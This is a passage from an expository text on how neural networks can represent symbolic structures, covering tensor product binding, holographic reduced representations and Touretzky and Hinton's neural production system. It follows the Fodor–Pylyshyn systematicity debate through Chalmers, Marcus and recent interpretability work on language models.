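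Unbinding also works in the other direction, from a word to its role. To find the role of cats in "cats chase dogs", we multiply each column of the table by (3/7, 1/7), the vector that gives 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. The results are 1 and 0, which form (1, 0), the vector for the subject role. If cats had both roles, the result would be the sum of the two role vectors.

### When roles overlap

The subject and object vectors in the example are fairly similar, with a dot product of 0.6. This helps with a weakness of separate blocks, where a connection learned for chimpanzees as agents does not apply to chimpanzees as patients. The dot product of two bound pairs is the dot product of the fillers times the dot product of the roles. For cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, this is 5 × 0.6 = 3, while for cats-as-subject with itself it is 5 × 1 = 5. So if training corrects a unit's response to cats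 as subjects, its response to cats as objects changes by 60% as much. With separate blocks, its response to cats as objects would not change.

The same overlap can cause errors if a network takes a shortcut and unbinds with the role vector itself instead of computing a dual vector. Multiplying the table by the subject vector (1, 0) gives (1.4, 2.8), which is cats plus 0.6 times dogs. Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion. When all role vectors have the same length, its size is the cosine of the angle between the two roles.

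The shortcut has the advantage that it still works, approximately, when there are more roles than exact unbinding allows. Smolensky calculated what happens if a designer picks role vectors of length 1 and N numbers at random. The average intrusion of one role into another is then about

√(2 / (π(N − 1)))

With 101 numbers this is 0.08, so the intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler at about 13 bindings. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the intrusions all point the same way, when in practice many cancel. A network with 13 separate blocks holds 13 fillers perfectly and has no room for another. With overlapping roles, each new binding instead makes the others a little less clear, which Smolensky calls graceful saturation.

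The formula can hold a structure only as well as its roles describe that structure. Suppose a network has to hold two pairs of letters at once, ab and cd, using the roles "first" and "second". The sum then contains a and c as first letters and b and d as second letters, so it is the same as the sum for ad and cb. Roles such as "comes before b" and "comes before d" keep the pairs apart. But roles based on neighbours can also fail. If each letter's role consists of the letters on either side of it, aaa and aaaa have the same set of bindings.

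### Changing a structure without taking it apart

Storing and retrieving parts is less than the definition of implementation requires, since changes in the vectors also have to match changes in the symbols. Smolensky made this a condition on operations. Encoding a structure and then applying the vector operation must give the same result as applying the symbolic operation and then encoding:

vector operation(encode(s)) = encode(symbolic operation(s))

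A rule that swaps subject and object shows how this can work. Multiply each row of the table for "cats chase dogs" by the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which turns the subject vector into the object vector and vice versa. The first row becomes:

1.4 × 0.6 + (−0.8) × 0.8 = 0.2

1.4 × 0.8 + (−0.8) × (−0.6) = 1.6

The second row becomes (3.6, 0.8), so the result is exactly the vector for "dogs chase cats". The calculation never recovered the separate vectors for cats or dogs. The matrix contains no information about animals and swaps any other pair of fillers equally well, just as a rule of logic applies to both whales and sparrows. Smolensky constructed similar operations for lists and trees. One matrix removes the first item of a list by deleting the binding for position 1 and moving every other filler up a position. Others extract the left or right branch of a tree.

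One thing that symbol systems do easily, comparing two tokens, needs more than a matrix. Smolensky noticed that the encodings of the strings ax, bx, ay and by are not linearly independent, however one chooses the vectors. The same goes for sentences about cats and dogs:

"cats chase dogs" + "dogs chase cats" = "cats chase cats" + "dogs chase dogs"

Both sides contain each animal once in each role. Suppose that a unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and that its output should be 1 if the subject and object are the same animal and 0 if they differ. Its outputs for the left side would have to add up to 0 and those for the right side to 2, but the two sums must be equal. The encoding alone is therefore not enough for this comparison, which also needs a nonlinear function, such as the max(0, x) in the small network that checked whether two inputs match. Ordinary neural networks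 have such functions between their layers, so they can still compare symbols.

### Sentences inside sentences

A tensor product is itself a list of numbers, so it can serve as a filler. In "Bill knows that cats chase dogs", the clause "cats chase dogs" is the object of the larger sentence. The clause has four numbers and the object role has two, so their product has eight. These are two copies of the clause's four numbers, one multiplied by 0.6 and the other by 0.8. Unbinding with (0, 1.25) drops the first copy and restores the second to full size, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Unbinding the result with (1, −0.75) then returns cats.

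Bill bound to the subject role has only four numbers, so one cannot add it to a list of eight. A designer can fix this by also binding Bill to a placeholder vector, so that every word is bound to the same number of vectors. But then the whole vector must be as large as its most deeply nested part requires. If fillers have 100 numbers and roles have 10, a simple clause takes 1,000 numbers, a clause within a clause takes 10,000, and four levels of clauses take a million.

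Another option is to give every position in the tree its own role, such as "subject of the object", so that only words are fillers. The vectors still grow with depth, because in a tree where every branch splits in two, the number of positions doubles with each level. Ten levels give 1,024 positions, and exact unbinding then takes role vectors with 1,024 numbers. Smolensky's proofs for trees of any depth use vectors with infinitely many numbers, which no real network has. He suggested limiting the depth, for example to four levels. People also lose track of deeply nested sentences, so a limit is not a serious flaw in a model of the mind. But a vector that grows with depth still cannot be a reduced description in Hinton's sense, which has to fit a whole clause into the units that normally hold one word.

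### Keeping the vector the same size

Tony Plate, who worked at the University of Toronto and discussed the problem with Hinton, found a way to stop the growth. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, replaced the tensor product with circular convolution, an operation from signal processing that turns two vectors of n numbers into one vector of n numbers. If c is the role and x the filler, the numbers in the result t are

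tⱼ = Σₖ cₖ xⱼ₋ₖ

where the sum runs over all positions k, and the subscripts wrap around, so that the position before the first is the last.

For a small example, let cats be (2, 1, 0) and let the subject role be (0.8, 0.4, −0.4). Their tensor product has nine numbers, in the rows (1.6, 0.8, −0.8), (0.8, 0.4, −0.4) and (0, 0, 0). Circular convolution adds these up along diagonals that wrap around at the edges:

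1.6 − 0.4 + 0 = 1.2

0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6

−0.8 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.4

Cats-as-subject is thus (1.2, 1.6, −0.4), no larger than cats alone. To unbind it, Plate uses a related operation, circular correlation, which takes the dot product of the role with the result at each of the three possible alignments:

0.8 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.6 + (−0.4) × (−0.4) = 1.76

0.8 × 1.6 + 0.4 × (−0.4) + (−0.4) × 1.2 = 0.64

0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 1.2 + (−0.4) × 1.6 = −0.48

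The answer, (1.76, 0.64, −0.48), resembles cats but is not the same vector. Plate therefore adds a clean-up memory, which stores the vector for every item in the system and returns the one closest to a noisy input. If the memory contains cats, (2, 1, 0), and dogs, (−1, 3, 0), their dot products with the noisy vector are 4.16 and 0.16. The first is larger, so the memory returns the exact vector for cats.

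In practice a vector has to hold several bindings, and each one adds noise when the network unbinds another. Plate draws the numbers at random so that each vector has a length of about 1. The noise from a second binding is then about as long as the correct answer, no matter how many numbers the vectors contain. But when they contain many, the noise is nearly perpendicular to any stored item. With 512 numbers, the dot product of the noise with an unrelated item is typically around 0.04, compared with about 1 for the correct answer with itself.

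Plate tested the scheme on short sentences, using vectors of 512 numbers. He encoded "Mark ate the fish" as

(eat + eater ⊛ Mark + eaten ⊛ the fish) / √3

where ⊛ stands for circular convolution and the division keeps the length close to 1. After unbinding the eater, the best match in the clean-up memory was Mark, with a score of 0.62, followed by John with 0.47 and Paul with 0.41. The other people scored high because Plate had built all the people from shared vectors for "being" and "person", plus an individual vector for each. If one chooses the random vectors afresh, the chance of retrieving Mark correctly is at least 99.6% with three other people in the memory and 98.4% with a hundred.

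He then put this sentence inside another, "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", which also takes 512 numbers. The tensor product of just one filler and one role of that length would have 262,144. One way to find out who ate is to unbind the inner sentence, clean it up and then unbind the eater, which gives Mark as clearly as before. Skipping the cleanup is faster, but Mark then scores only 0.27 to Paul's 0.23. Hinton had expected networks to face this kind of choice between expanding a structure in stages and working on it as a whole.

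The vectors also met Hinton's other requirement for reduced descriptions, that a network should learn something from them without expanding them. The vector for "John saw the fish" had a dot product of 0.71 with the vector for "John saw Mark", but only 0.33 with the vector for "The fish saw John", which has the same words in different roles.

How much fits? Plate's approximate formula for the size n of a vector that stores k pairs is

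n = 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / (30q⁴))

where m is the number of items in the clean-up memory and q is the chance of making any mistake in recovering the pairs. Three pairs from 1,024 items, with a 1% chance of error, need about 370 numbers. Six pairs need about 660. With three pairs and a million items, the figure is about 480, so a thousand times more vocabulary costs less than three extra pairs. The scheme suits small structures with words from a large vocabulary, and Plate advised against using it for long lists. He also noted that it stores information inefficiently. Identifying three pairs out of 1,024 items takes at most 60 bits, and a vector of 512 numbers has room for far more than that.

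The compression can also introduce ambiguity. Circular convolution gives the same result in either order, so when a sentence contains two clauses of the same type, the agent of an object and the object of an agent may get the same role vector. Plate proposed shuffling the numbers in one vector before combining it with the other, so that the order affects the result.

### A family of schemes

Researchers have devised many such schemes, called vector symbolic architectures. *Neural representations of compositional structures* (Stewart, Bekolay and Eliasmith, 2011) summarises what they share. Each basic symbol has a vector of many numbers. Superposition combines vectors into one that resembles all of them, while binding combines them into one that resembles none of them. A red square, for instance, becomes colour ⊗ red + shape ⊗ square, where ⊗ is binding and + is superposition.

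The schemes differ mainly in how they bind. Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute multiplies the first number of one vector by the first number of the other, the second by the second, and so on. In the example of cats as the subject, this gives (1.6, 0.4, 0), which is one diagonal of the table of nine products. Pentti Kanerva's Binary Spatter Codes use strings of zeros and ones. According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major schemes are special cases of a linearly transformed tensor product:

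W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here W is a matrix that stretches, mixes or compresses the products, and b is a fixed vector. For circular convolution with three numbers, W has three rows of nine entries, all 0 or 1, and each row adds up the products on one diagonal. The letter pairs that became unreadable when [3, 1] turned into [9, 2] fit the formula too, with a W that mixes the numbers without losing any information.

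This generality lets anyone search for structure in a trained network without first guessing which scheme training may have found. However, a good fit to the formula would not be enough to identify the scheme. The difference can matter because some schemes allow exact unbinding and others only approximate unbinding.

Stewart and colleagues showed that the schemes also work in simulated neurons that communicate by spikes, which are closer to the brain. They used these neurons to build circular convolution for vectors of 100 numbers. The same group of neurons could represent red, a red square or "Sally throws ball", depending on its firing pattern. Some neurons seemed to stand for a single symbol, because they fired for a circle and for none of the other shapes. When the researchers tried a wider range of inputs, these neurons fired for other things too. In a group of 5,000 neurons, the researchers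 could destroy the half most specific to an item before the group's accuracy in representing it fell noticeably.

### A production system built from neurons

Touretzky and Hinton had a working symbol processor several years before Smolensky published his general theory. Their 1985 paper, *Symbols Among the Neurons*, described a network that ran a production system. Its first version had about 7,000 units, each either on or off.

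The system's working memory held triples of letters such as (F A B). An alphabet of 25 letters allows 15,625 triples, but the network represented them all with 2,000 memory units. Each unit had a table of six randomly chosen letters for each of the three positions, and it responded to any triple whose letters all appeared in the tables for their positions. Each unit therefore responded to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 triples, and each triple matched about 28 units. To store (F A B), the network switched on its 28 units. The triple counted as present if nearly all of them were on. Two unrelated triples shared less than one unit on average, so the memory could hold about six triples at once and tolerate a few errors.

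Similar triples were harder to keep apart. If the memory contains (F A A), (F A B) and (F A C), then on average about half the units for (F A X) are already on, although nobody stored that triple. After six such triples, the figure is about 80%. It becomes hard to tell which triples beginning with F A were stored, but it is still clear that (G K Q), for example, was not. Smolensky later showed that this memory is a tensor product with most of the possible products left out. Each unit computes one product, because it is on if its table contains a triple's first, second and third letters, which amounts to multiplying three numbers that are each 0 or 1.

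If (F A A) and (F B B) were both in memory, a typical rule removed them and added (G A B). The network applied its rules in two alternating steps.

1. *Matching.* Two further groups of 2,000 units received input from the memory. Units within each group inhibited one another until only about 28 stayed on, enough for one triple. Each rule had 40 units of its own, which became active when one group held the rule's first triple and the other held its second. The units of a rule excited each other and inhibited those of other rules, so the network settled into a state in which one rule had won.
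2. *Acting.* The program opened a gate between the rule units and the memory. The winning rule's units switched on the memory units for (G A B) and switched off those for the other two triples. Then the gate closed.

A second version of the network handled variables. One of its rules required the triples (x A B) and (x C D), where x could be any letter but had to be the same in both. The rule matched (F A B) with (F C D), but not with (G C D). Touretzky and Hinton added 40 "bind" units for each of the 25 letters. Each letter's bind units received input from units in both matching groups that had that letter in the first column of their tables. The 25 sets of bind units competed, and if F won, its bind units strengthened triples beginning with F in both matching groups, which helped the network settle on a consistent match. When the rule fired, the bind units also determined which letter the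 memory used in place of x.

In one overnight test, the network fired more than a thousand rules in a repeating cycle of six memory states, and its memory showed no sign of deteriorating. A test with variables went about equally well. This is stronger evidence than a formula for storing sentences, because the network carried out a long sequence of symbolic steps, each of which depended on the one before.

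The system was still very limited. Touretzky and Hinton tested it with only about six rules, and a variable could appear only in the first position of a triple. They also assumed that exactly one rule, with one value for its variable, would match at any time. Even then, the network could select the wrong rule. Suppose four rules each match one triple in memory, (A A A), but lack their other triple, while a fifth rule matches completely. Together, the four can strengthen (A A A) so much that the network settles on one of them, or on no valid match. An ordinary production system would check each rule and find the right one. Touretzky and Hinton planned to use a more thorough search, which adds randomness at first and gradually reduces it, so that the network is less likely to get stuck in a poor match. *A Distributed Connectionist Production System* (Touretzky and Hinton, 1988), a longer account,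 lists among its aims demonstrating that networks can represent and use explicit rules.

### From construction to learning

These constructions answer the first of the three questions about vectors and symbols. Vectors can implement symbolic structures, exactly if the structures are small enough for the available units and approximately if they are larger. Conventional computers also have finite memory, so the size limit is a weaker objection than it may seem.

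But people designed all of these representations. Touretzky and Hinton set the weights of their production system in advance, and Plate's scheme involves no learning. Smolensky discussed networks that learn to turn one structure into another, but he assumed that the researcher would convert the symbols into tensor products before training. He considered the learning methods of 1990 too weak to find good representations of language unaided. If learning methods ever did succeed, he added, someone would still have to explain the result, and the explanation would probably need mathematics like his.

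Early evidence about learning was mixed. Jordan Pollack had trained networks to compress trees into vectors of fixed size and expand them again. Plate reported that the training was slow and that the networks varied greatly in how well they handled new structures. Stewart and colleagues trained simulated neurons to perform circular convolution on vectors of three numbers, but learning slowed as the vectors grew, so they calculated the weights for their larger models instead of training them. They had also chosen which operation the network would learn, whereas a language model is trained only to predict the next token.

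Standard networks also have no built-in way to compute a tensor product. Smolensky's binding units multiply the activations of two other units, whereas ordinary units work with weighted sums. A network with enough ordinary units can approximate this multiplication, but training has to find the necessary weights. It might instead produce separate blocks for each role, or a collection of shortcuts that work on the training examples but follow no general scheme.

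## If vectors implement symbols, is the network just a symbol system?

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks would add little to psychology even if symbolic structures could be encoded in vectors. They held that a network without symbolic structures cannot explain how people think, while a network with them is only another kind of hardware for a symbol system, and the explanation lies in that system. Smolensky thought his tensor products avoided this dilemma, and philosophers argued for much of the next decade about whether they do.

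### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn called a system "Classical" if it meets two conditions. First, its complex representations have parts that are also representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Second, its processes respond to that arrangement, so a single rule can apply to every representation of a given form.

They compared two machines that can both infer A from "A and B". One is a small network with a node labeled "A and B" and another labeled "A". When the first node becomes active, it activates the second. The other machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The same rule lets it infer C from "C and D", but the network would need more nodes and another connection to do that. The expression "A and B" on the tape contains an "A", but the node labeled "A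 and B" does not. Its label is only for the reader, and the network would behave the same with any other label.

Systematicity was Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence that minds are like the tape machine. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers have no such gaps. Linguists explain this by saying that sentences have parts. Anyone who has learned that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, can form both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn reasoned that thoughts must have parts too, since understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. They expected the same of animals, and were prepared to bet that any animal that can learn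 to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

Their argument, in outline, is this:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
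3. A system with such parts and processes is a symbol system.
4. A network therefore either lacks them, and cannot explain systematicity, or has them, and implements a symbol system.

Brian McLaughlin, who joined Fodor in the later debate, was still defending this dilemma two decades later in *Systematicity redux*.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as hardware. They pointed out that an ordinary computer is also a network of simple elements that switch when their input is strong enough, although nobody would describe its programs in those terms. They added that every lower level of description also implements thought, including quantum mechanics, which places hardly any limits on theories of reasoning.

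The weakest part of the argument is the move from single nodes to patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave each concept its own node in their examples, and they wrote that nothing would change if each node were a pattern over many units. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that if the argument ruled out every use of patterns, it would also rule out a network that implements a Turing machine. Everyone in the debate agreed that such a network is possible, and it can certainly handle structured expressions.

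Chalmers traced the mistake to the assumption that each concept is always represented by its own units in a fixed state. Tensor products don't fit this assumption, because a concept's pattern depends on its role. In the earlier example of "cats chase dogs", cats as subject has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), while cats as object has the rows (1.2, 1.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Fodor and Pylyshyn had also written that there were no serious proposals for giving networks this kind of structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had made numerous attempts, and that structure therefore could not be the main point of disagreement.

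### Real constituents that are only roughly symbols

Smolensky published his first reply in 1987, before Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper appeared in print. He accepted that thoughts have constituents and that mental processes respond to them, but he rejected the third step, that any such system must be a symbol system.

In a symbol system, the rules apply to the same tokens that have meanings. The rule for "P and Q", for example, acts on the marks that stand for P and Q. In a network with distributed representations, meaning and rules belong to different levels. A pattern over many units means "cats", but the exact laws describe how single units respond to their inputs, and a single unit means little. Smolensky called this a split-level architecture. Guarini later drew on it in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* to argue that networks can account for systematicity without implementing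 a Classical system.

Smolensky's best-known example shows why he thought the constituents were only roughly symbols. Subtracting a network's pattern for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as it is in a cup, a hot liquid that touches porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves a pattern for something dry and ground. A symbol is the same token wherever it appears, but these two patterns are only similar enough to share the label "coffee", and no single pattern occurs in every thought about coffee.

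The tensor products for "cats chase dogs" have no such blurring, because they use the same vector for cats in every role. The symbolic description becomes approximate when the fillers change a little with context, as they do in networks that learn their own representations. Smolensky compared symbolic theories to Newtonian mechanics, which describes large objects very well although the exact laws are quantum mechanical.

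### Can a constituent cause anything if it is not there?

Fodor and McLaughlin answered Smolensky in 1990. When a machine writes "cats chase dogs" on a tape, it also writes "cats", and that mark can affect what happens next. But when the network encodes "cats chase dogs" as a tensor product, its units hold the rows (1.4, −0.8) and (2.8, 2.4), and none of them hold (2, 1), the vector for cats. Fodor and McLaughlin called such constituents imaginary. They argued that an imaginary constituent cannot cause anything, so it cannot explain why mental processes respond to structure.

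The example supports part of this. The same table is also the sum of (1.4, 2.8) bound to (1, 0) and (−0.8, 2.4) bound to (0, 1), and we could write it as a sum in infinitely many other ways. Nothing in the vector itself makes cats and dogs its parts rather than (1.4, 2.8) and (−0.8, 2.4).

Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, distinguishes between concatenative and functional schemes for representing complex expressions. In a concatenative scheme, a complex expression physically contains a token of each of its parts, as "P and Q" contains a "P". A functional scheme requires only general and reliable ways of building an expression from its parts and recovering them.

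His example of a functional scheme is the numbering that the logician Kurt Gödel invented for formulas. Suppose that "not" has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5. The formula "not P" then gets the number

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

The numeral 1944 contains neither a 3 nor a 5, but anyone can recover both by counting how many times 1944 can be divided by 2 and by 3. Van Gelder put tensor products in the functional group, along with Hinton's reduced descriptions and Pollack's compressed trees. On his account, these vectors represent symbolic structures without being symbolic.

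Classical theorists could reply that ordinary computers also use functional schemes. For example, a compressed text file has no separate stretch of bits for each word. But a word processor decompresses the file before editing the text, so the words are physically present when they have their effects. If networks also had to unbind every constituent before using it, Fodor and McLaughlin could say that only the unbound constituents have any effects. The question is therefore whether a process can respond to a constituent without first unbinding it.

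Simple arithmetic can do this with Gödel's numbers. A machine can identify 1944 as a negation by checking that it is divisible by 8 but not by 16, without having to write down a 3. The matrix that turned "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats" similarly swapped the animals' roles without producing a separate vector for either animal.

Ordinary causal explanations also refer to components that have no separate physical existence. A boat travelling north-east makes a single movement, which we could divide into components in any number of ways. But if the river's far bank lies due north, the northward component is the relevant one, because it determines when the boat arrives. Similarly, a network's later layers determine which components of a vector are relevant. If they swap or read out roles using the subject and object vectors, then the relevant parts of the table are cats and dogs rather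 than (1.4, 2.8).

The causal definition of implementation given earlier fits this view. If changing the part of the vector that encodes cats-as-subject changes the network's behaviour to match, the constituent has a causal role, even though no single unit holds it. The objection does show that researchers have to make that change and observe its effects, as they have since done with language models, because a constituent can be calculated from a vector without having a causal role.

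### A network that transforms whole sentences

The swap matrix was designed by hand. In an experiment published in 1990, Chalmers tested whether a trained network could also work on structured sentences without taking them apart. The task was to turn active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", into passive ones, such as "Michael is loved by John".

He used five names and five verbs, which give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 active sentences and the same number of passive ones. The experiment had two parts:

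1. *Encoding.* Chalmers drew each sentence as a tree in which every branching point has three branches. He trained one of Pollack's compression networks to squeeze the three branches, with 13 numbers each, into 13 numbers and then reproduce the original 39. For a sentence with a smaller tree inside it, the network first compressed the smaller tree, then used the result as one branch of the larger tree. Every sentence therefore ended up as a vector of 13 numbers, which the network could expand again.
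2. *Transformation.* A second network took the 13 numbers for an active sentence and had to produce the 13 numbers for its passive counterpart. Chalmers trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs, then gave it the other 50 active sentences.

When the first network decoded the results, all 50 were the correct passive sentences. Converting passive sentences to active also worked 100% of the time. A network that had only memorised the 75 pairs could not have answered correctly for new sentences. Yet the second network never received the names and verbs separately, and it did not extract them along the way.

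The test was fairly easy in one respect. The training set contained 75 of the 125 possible sentences, so every name had almost certainly appeared in it as both subject and object, and the network only had to handle new combinations of words, not words in new positions. Chalmers did not offer the network as a model of how people learn, since people do not need to see more than half of all possible sentences to master the passive.

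Chalmers also trained the encoding network on all 250 sentences, including those used to test the transformation network. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that when he trained the encoding network on only a sample, it had limited success with the rest. The paper attributes this to his choice of vectors for the individual words and reports perfect generalisation with a different choice. Even so, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether models of this kind, including Chalmers's, met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

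The experiment counts against Fodor and McLaughlin's causal objection, because the outputs depended on who loved whom even though no units held a separate token for either person. Chalmers also concluded that the network in no sense implemented a Classical procedure. A Classical program has to find the subject, verb and object and then copy each into its new place, whereas the network does all of this in one operation.

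Whether he was right depends on which symbolic machine we compare the network with. If the machine turns active sentences into passive ones in a single step, the network's changes match the machine's for every sentence in the test, so the network implements it for that task. If the machine goes through separate stages of finding and copying, the network has no states that correspond to those stages. Two people can therefore agree on everything the network does and still disagree about whether it "merely implements" a symbol system. The philosopher Eric Lormand took the Classical side in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*. He agreed that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but maintained that the proposed counterexamples, including Chalmers's, do not refute their conclusion.

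### Does systematicity have to be a law?

Fodor and McLaughlin had another objection, which no single experiment could answer. They regarded it as a law that minds are systematic, so a theory has to explain why minds must be that way. Smolensky's network design permits systematicity but does not require it. He could wire up a network in which the ability to represent "a loves b" guarantees the ability to represent "b loves a", but he could just as easily wire up one that links "a loves b" to some unrelated thought.

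Chalmers replied that this compares the wrong cases. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, yet nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. He argued that the test should be whether normal development leads to a systematic mind under a reasonable range of conditions. He acknowledged that researchers in 1993 could point to systematic networks but had no account of how a mind would develop systematicity.

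Symbol systems do not guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could easily write a Classical program that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". To exclude such programs, a Classical theory also needs an account of how minds acquire their rules. With neural networks, researchers can at least study development experimentally, by training the same design many times with different starting weights and data and seeing how often structure appears.

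### Eliminativism, implementationalism and limitivism

The positions in this debate now have names, which McCoy and colleagues define roughly as follows:

- *Eliminativism* holds that theories of cognition can do without symbols. A symbolic description may sometimes be useful, but it does not capture what actually happens inside.
- *Implementationalism* holds that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. This is Fodor and Pylyshyn's view.
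- *Limitivism* holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit, but in practice match them only approximately. McCoy and colleagues credit this view to Smolensky.

The test proposed earlier for Hinton's two claims also distinguishes these views. In that test, researchers edit the vector for an animal and watch the network's answers. Exact implementation predicts that the answers will always match those of a symbolic program, while eliminativism predicts that no such program will predict them well. Limitivism predicts that the answers will usually match, and that some mismatches will depend on details the program ignores, such as how similar two animals are.

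Hinton's views fall under more than one of these names. The 1986 chapter on distributed representations is close to limitivism, because it treats a symbolic description as capturing only the coarse features of a network. The reduced descriptions of 1988 also fit limitivism, or implementationalism if one emphasises their resemblance to memory addresses. His 2020 statement that symbols exist only in the outside world is eliminativist, at least about symbols in the narrow sense he had adopted by then. The limitivist and eliminativist views overlapped in time, since McCoy and colleagues' reference for eliminativism is another 1986 text that Hinton co-authored.

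McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism. When they edited the encodings inside OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the model's behaviour changed as their symbolic description predicted in about 90% of cases. They take the successes as evidence against eliminativism and the failures as evidence against exact implementation. The second inference is weaker, because some failures may have occurred because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or estimated the vectors imprecisely, rather than because the network is only roughly symbolic. The failures would support limitivism only if they followed a pattern that comes from the network.

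The view also needs to specify its limit. McCoy and colleagues list several candidates, including unlimited training, unlimited network size and zero noise, but do not choose between them. Each would lead to a different prediction. For example, if the limit is unlimited network size, larger models should have fewer mismatches.

The choice between these views matters more than it would if implementation were as uninteresting as Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, because even a network that exactly implements a symbol system could have properties that other symbol systems lack. McCoy and colleagues mention that it might tolerate damage better and could learn from data by gradually adjusting its weights, which is hard to do with discrete rules. Chalmers added that handling structure is only one of the things a mind does. He imagined two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, telling the first cognitive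 psychologists that any theory that explains conditioning merely implements behaviourism. An account of structure would still leave perception, memory and judgments of similarity to explain, and a network that implements a symbol system for grammar may handle those quite differently.

### Marcus's case for operations over variables

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made a more specific argument for implementationalism in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He argued that people learn rules that apply to any item, that doing so requires variables, and that the standard networks of the time could not learn such rules from examples.

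His simplest illustration is a task that consists of copying the input. Suppose a network receives four-digit binary numbers, one digit per input unit, and has to reproduce them on four output units. All the training examples are even numbers, so they end in 0:

0010 → 0010

1000 → 1000

0110 → 0110

A person who sees these examples and is then given 1111 will usually answer 1111. The network tends to answer 1110.

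The reason lies in how it learns. In the simplest version, with input units connected directly to output units, training changes each weight by

change in weight = learning rate × error of the output unit × activation of the input unit

The last input unit is always 0 during training, so the weights leading from it never change, and the network doesn't learn what to do when that unit is on. The last output unit learns only to stay off. The other output units learn to copy their digits, but they have their own weights, so the last unit doesn't learn to copy from their training. Adding a layer between input and output doesn't solve this, because each output unit still has separate incoming weights. A rule with a variable, such as "output x for any x", would copy the last digit too.

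Marcus and colleagues then looked for rules of this kind in infants. In a 1999 study, seven-month-olds listened to made-up sentences such as "ga ti ga", in which the first and last syllables match. They then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, and paid more attention to those that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to those that followed it, such as "wo fe wo". Marcus took this as evidence that infants learn a relation between variables, since they could not have learned anything about the new syllables themselves.

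He did not deny that neurons could carry out such operations, and he discussed how they might. He argued that a successful network will contain variables, and operations that apply to any value of those variables, whatever its designers call them. On this view, a successful network has to implement an explicit symbol system.

One reply is that a particular network design causes the copying failure. If the same weights process every digit, what the network learns about the first digit applies to the last. Transformers share weights across positions, and their attention lets the content at one position determine what the network looks up at another. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to how a computer finds items in its memory. They also describe induction heads, parts of trained transformers that copy material from the input to the output largely regardless of what it is. The models learn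 this copying rule in training rather than having it written in by hand, although the shared weights make it much easier to learn.

Marcus could accept all of this and say that an induction head is an operation over a variable. Transformers would then be evidence for his view of what a successful network must contain, but against the idea that someone has to build the symbolic machinery in by hand. His negative claim also still has some support. Griffiths and colleagues report that new architectures alone have not solved the problem, and that networks trained on perfectly systematic data can still fail to generalise systematically. Progress has come from meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems and gets better at drawing the right general rule from a few examples.

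The evidence from infants is harder to explain away. According to Griffiths and colleagues, people learn a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. McCoy and colleagues conclude from their results that symbolic structure can emerge in a system that started without any, but they allow that learning as quickly as a child does may require a predisposition towards symbols.

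### What role is left for symbols?

Griffiths and colleagues try to settle the debate by separating two questions that a theory of the mind can answer, a distinction they take from the vision scientist David Marr. We can explain how birds fly by the principles of aerodynamics, which determine what any wing must do, or by the feathers, muscles and bones that do it in birds. Marr called the first kind of explanation the computational level. In cognitive science, his algorithmic level describes the representations and processes that carry out the computation.

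On this proposal, symbols still belong at the computational level. Grammar describes what a speaker has to get right, and logic describes which conclusions follow from which premises. A network that approximates grammar or logic succeeds because they correctly describe its task, so we need them to fully explain its behaviour. Its internal processes may still contain no grammatical or logical rules.

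Griffiths and colleagues think modern networks have weakened the traditional evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. Researchers used to infer inner symbols from the way people combine familiar elements, produce new sentences and learn from few examples. Networks now do these things to a considerable degree. Even GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave about two thirds of its sentences a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data had. People are also less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. People's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgments of whether an argument is logically valid, and the same happens in language models.

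An implementationalist can use a gap in this reasoning. If the networks behave this way because they implement symbol systems, the old inference from behaviour to inner symbols was sound after all. Griffiths and colleagues recognise this possibility, and say that support for symbols at the algorithmic level must come either from new kinds of evidence or from showing that networks produce the behaviour by implementing symbol systems. McCoy, who co-wrote that paper, and other colleagues later argued that symbols are important in the networks' internal processing as well as in their training.

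Language models learn from sentences, mathematics and computer code, all of which people produce with symbolic systems. Some also train with programs that check their reasoning by formal rules. Griffiths and colleagues argue that this training seems critical to the abilities in question. A model's fluency therefore does not show that symbols were dispensable, since the model learned from people who used external symbolic systems and may have had internal ones too. Children also grow up surrounded by language, so human abilities could depend on symbolic systems in the same way. But the source of the data does not tell us what form the learner's knowledge takes, in models or in people. A network trained on grammatical sentences could learn grammatical rules or a very good approximation to them.

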